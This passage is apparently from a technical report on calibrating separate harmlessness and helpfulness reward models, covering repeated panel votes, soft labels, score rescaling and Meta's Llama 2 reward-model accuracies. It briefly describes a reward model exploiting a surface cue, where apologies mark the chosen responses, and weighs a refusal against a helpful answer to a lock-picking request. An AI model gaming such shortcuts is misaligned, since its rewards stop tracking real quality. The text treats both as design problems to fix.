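To separate noisy pairs from subtle ones, the developer next has one panel judge the 400 narrow pairs, with nine votes on each. A pair counts as reliable if at least eight votes agree, which happens only 4 percent of the time when people have no preference between the responses. In this example, 60 of the narrow harmlessness pairs and 120 of the narrow helpfulness pairs pass. The panel disagrees with the original label on 18 of those 120, so the developer reverses those 18 labels.

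Using the same panel for both sets matters because panels can differ in how reliably they notice a difference in quality. Suppose 95 percent of the harmlessness judges would notice a given difference. If the helpfulness judges' scale were half as large, only 81 percent of them would notice it. At least eight of nine votes would then agree 93 percent of the time in the harmlessness set but only 47 percent in the helpfulness set, so the rule would discard many more helpfulness pairs even if their responses differed just as much.

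Pairs that fail the test can still be useful. If a pair gets five votes to four, the developer can train the reward model to predict a 56 percent preference for the response with more votes. This keeps a record of the disagreement, which is especially important for moral questions.

In 270 of the 300 harmlessness pairs with wide gaps, only the chosen response opens with an apology. A reward model could therefore use this surface cue to get at least 90 percent of them right without learning anything about harm. The developer rewrites the openings until apologies are equally common in chosen and rejected responses. This may make the pairs harder for the model, but the remaining differences are closer to the ones it should learn.

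The developer then trains the two reward models and scores the anchor pairs with both. The helpfulness model's score gaps are two-thirds as wide as the harmlessness model's. The expected ratio was one-half, but the panel's votes made the helpfulness labels more consistent. Dividing the helpfulness scores by two-thirds puts both models on the same scale.

Suppose someone locked out of their own house asks how to pick the lock. A refusal leads by 1.0 on harmlessness, and a helpful answer leads by 0.8 on helpfulness, so the refusal would win without calibration. Calibration raises the helpful answer's lead to 1.2 and leaves the refusal's at 1.0, so the helpful answer wins if the objectives have equal weight. If the developer decides that harmlessness should count twice as much, the refusal wins by 2.0 to 1.2. In both cases, the outcome follows from a decision about weights that the developer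 can explain and others can challenge.

The scale could also be corrected in the loss, by training one model on both sets and using $-\log\sigma(0.5\,m)$ for each helpfulness pair. Fully trained, the model would reach margins twice as wide on those pairs. But the correction also halves the size of the initial gradient on the margin, from 0.5 to 0.25, so in a short run it would weaken helpfulness even further. Correcting the scores after training avoids this.

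*Reporting.* Meta's results show why the final report should separate levels of difficulty. The table gives the accuracy of each of its reward models on its own objective:

| Objective | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

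The two models' average accuracies differ by only 1.3 points, but the safety model is almost 14 points more accurate on the clearest preferences. *Llama 2* adds that accuracy on clear preferences matters most for the quality of the final chat model. A developer should therefore also test the language model itself on new prompts where the objectives conflict before concluding that better accuracy on close pairs has helped.

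### Evidence for the procedure and its main risk

Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, often for other purposes. Transport researchers routinely estimate the relative scale of two data sources, and shared criteria have linked a language model's judgments across search queries. Correcting 1,000 suspicious LMArena labels made a reward model much better at recognizing unsafe answers. *GDPO* and MAESTRO provide evidence on combining rewards. But no published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure or shown that anchor pairs bring a model's values closer to what its developer intended.

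The procedure is also expensive, since the developer in the example collects 5,600 extra votes to calibrate 800 pairs. With a larger dataset, they could collect repeated votes on a sample and use the results to predict which other pairs are reliable. A fair test would compare the procedure with spending the same money on new pairs.

The main risk is that raising the weight of hard pairs also raises the weight of wrong labels. Suppose 5 percent of the labels on wide-gap pairs and 30 percent of those on narrow-gap pairs are wrong. Then 17.5 percent of the labels in the original 800 pairs are wrong. If the developer triples the weight of the narrow-gap pairs without checking them, wrong labels account for almost 24 percent of the total weight.

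Habits that judges share don't cancel out the way random mistakes partly do. If judges choose the longer response whenever they can't decide, tripling the weight of close pairs also triples the pressure on the model to write at length. Collecting repeated votes would expose careless clicks but not this habit, because judges who share it would agree on the longer response and make the pair look reliable.
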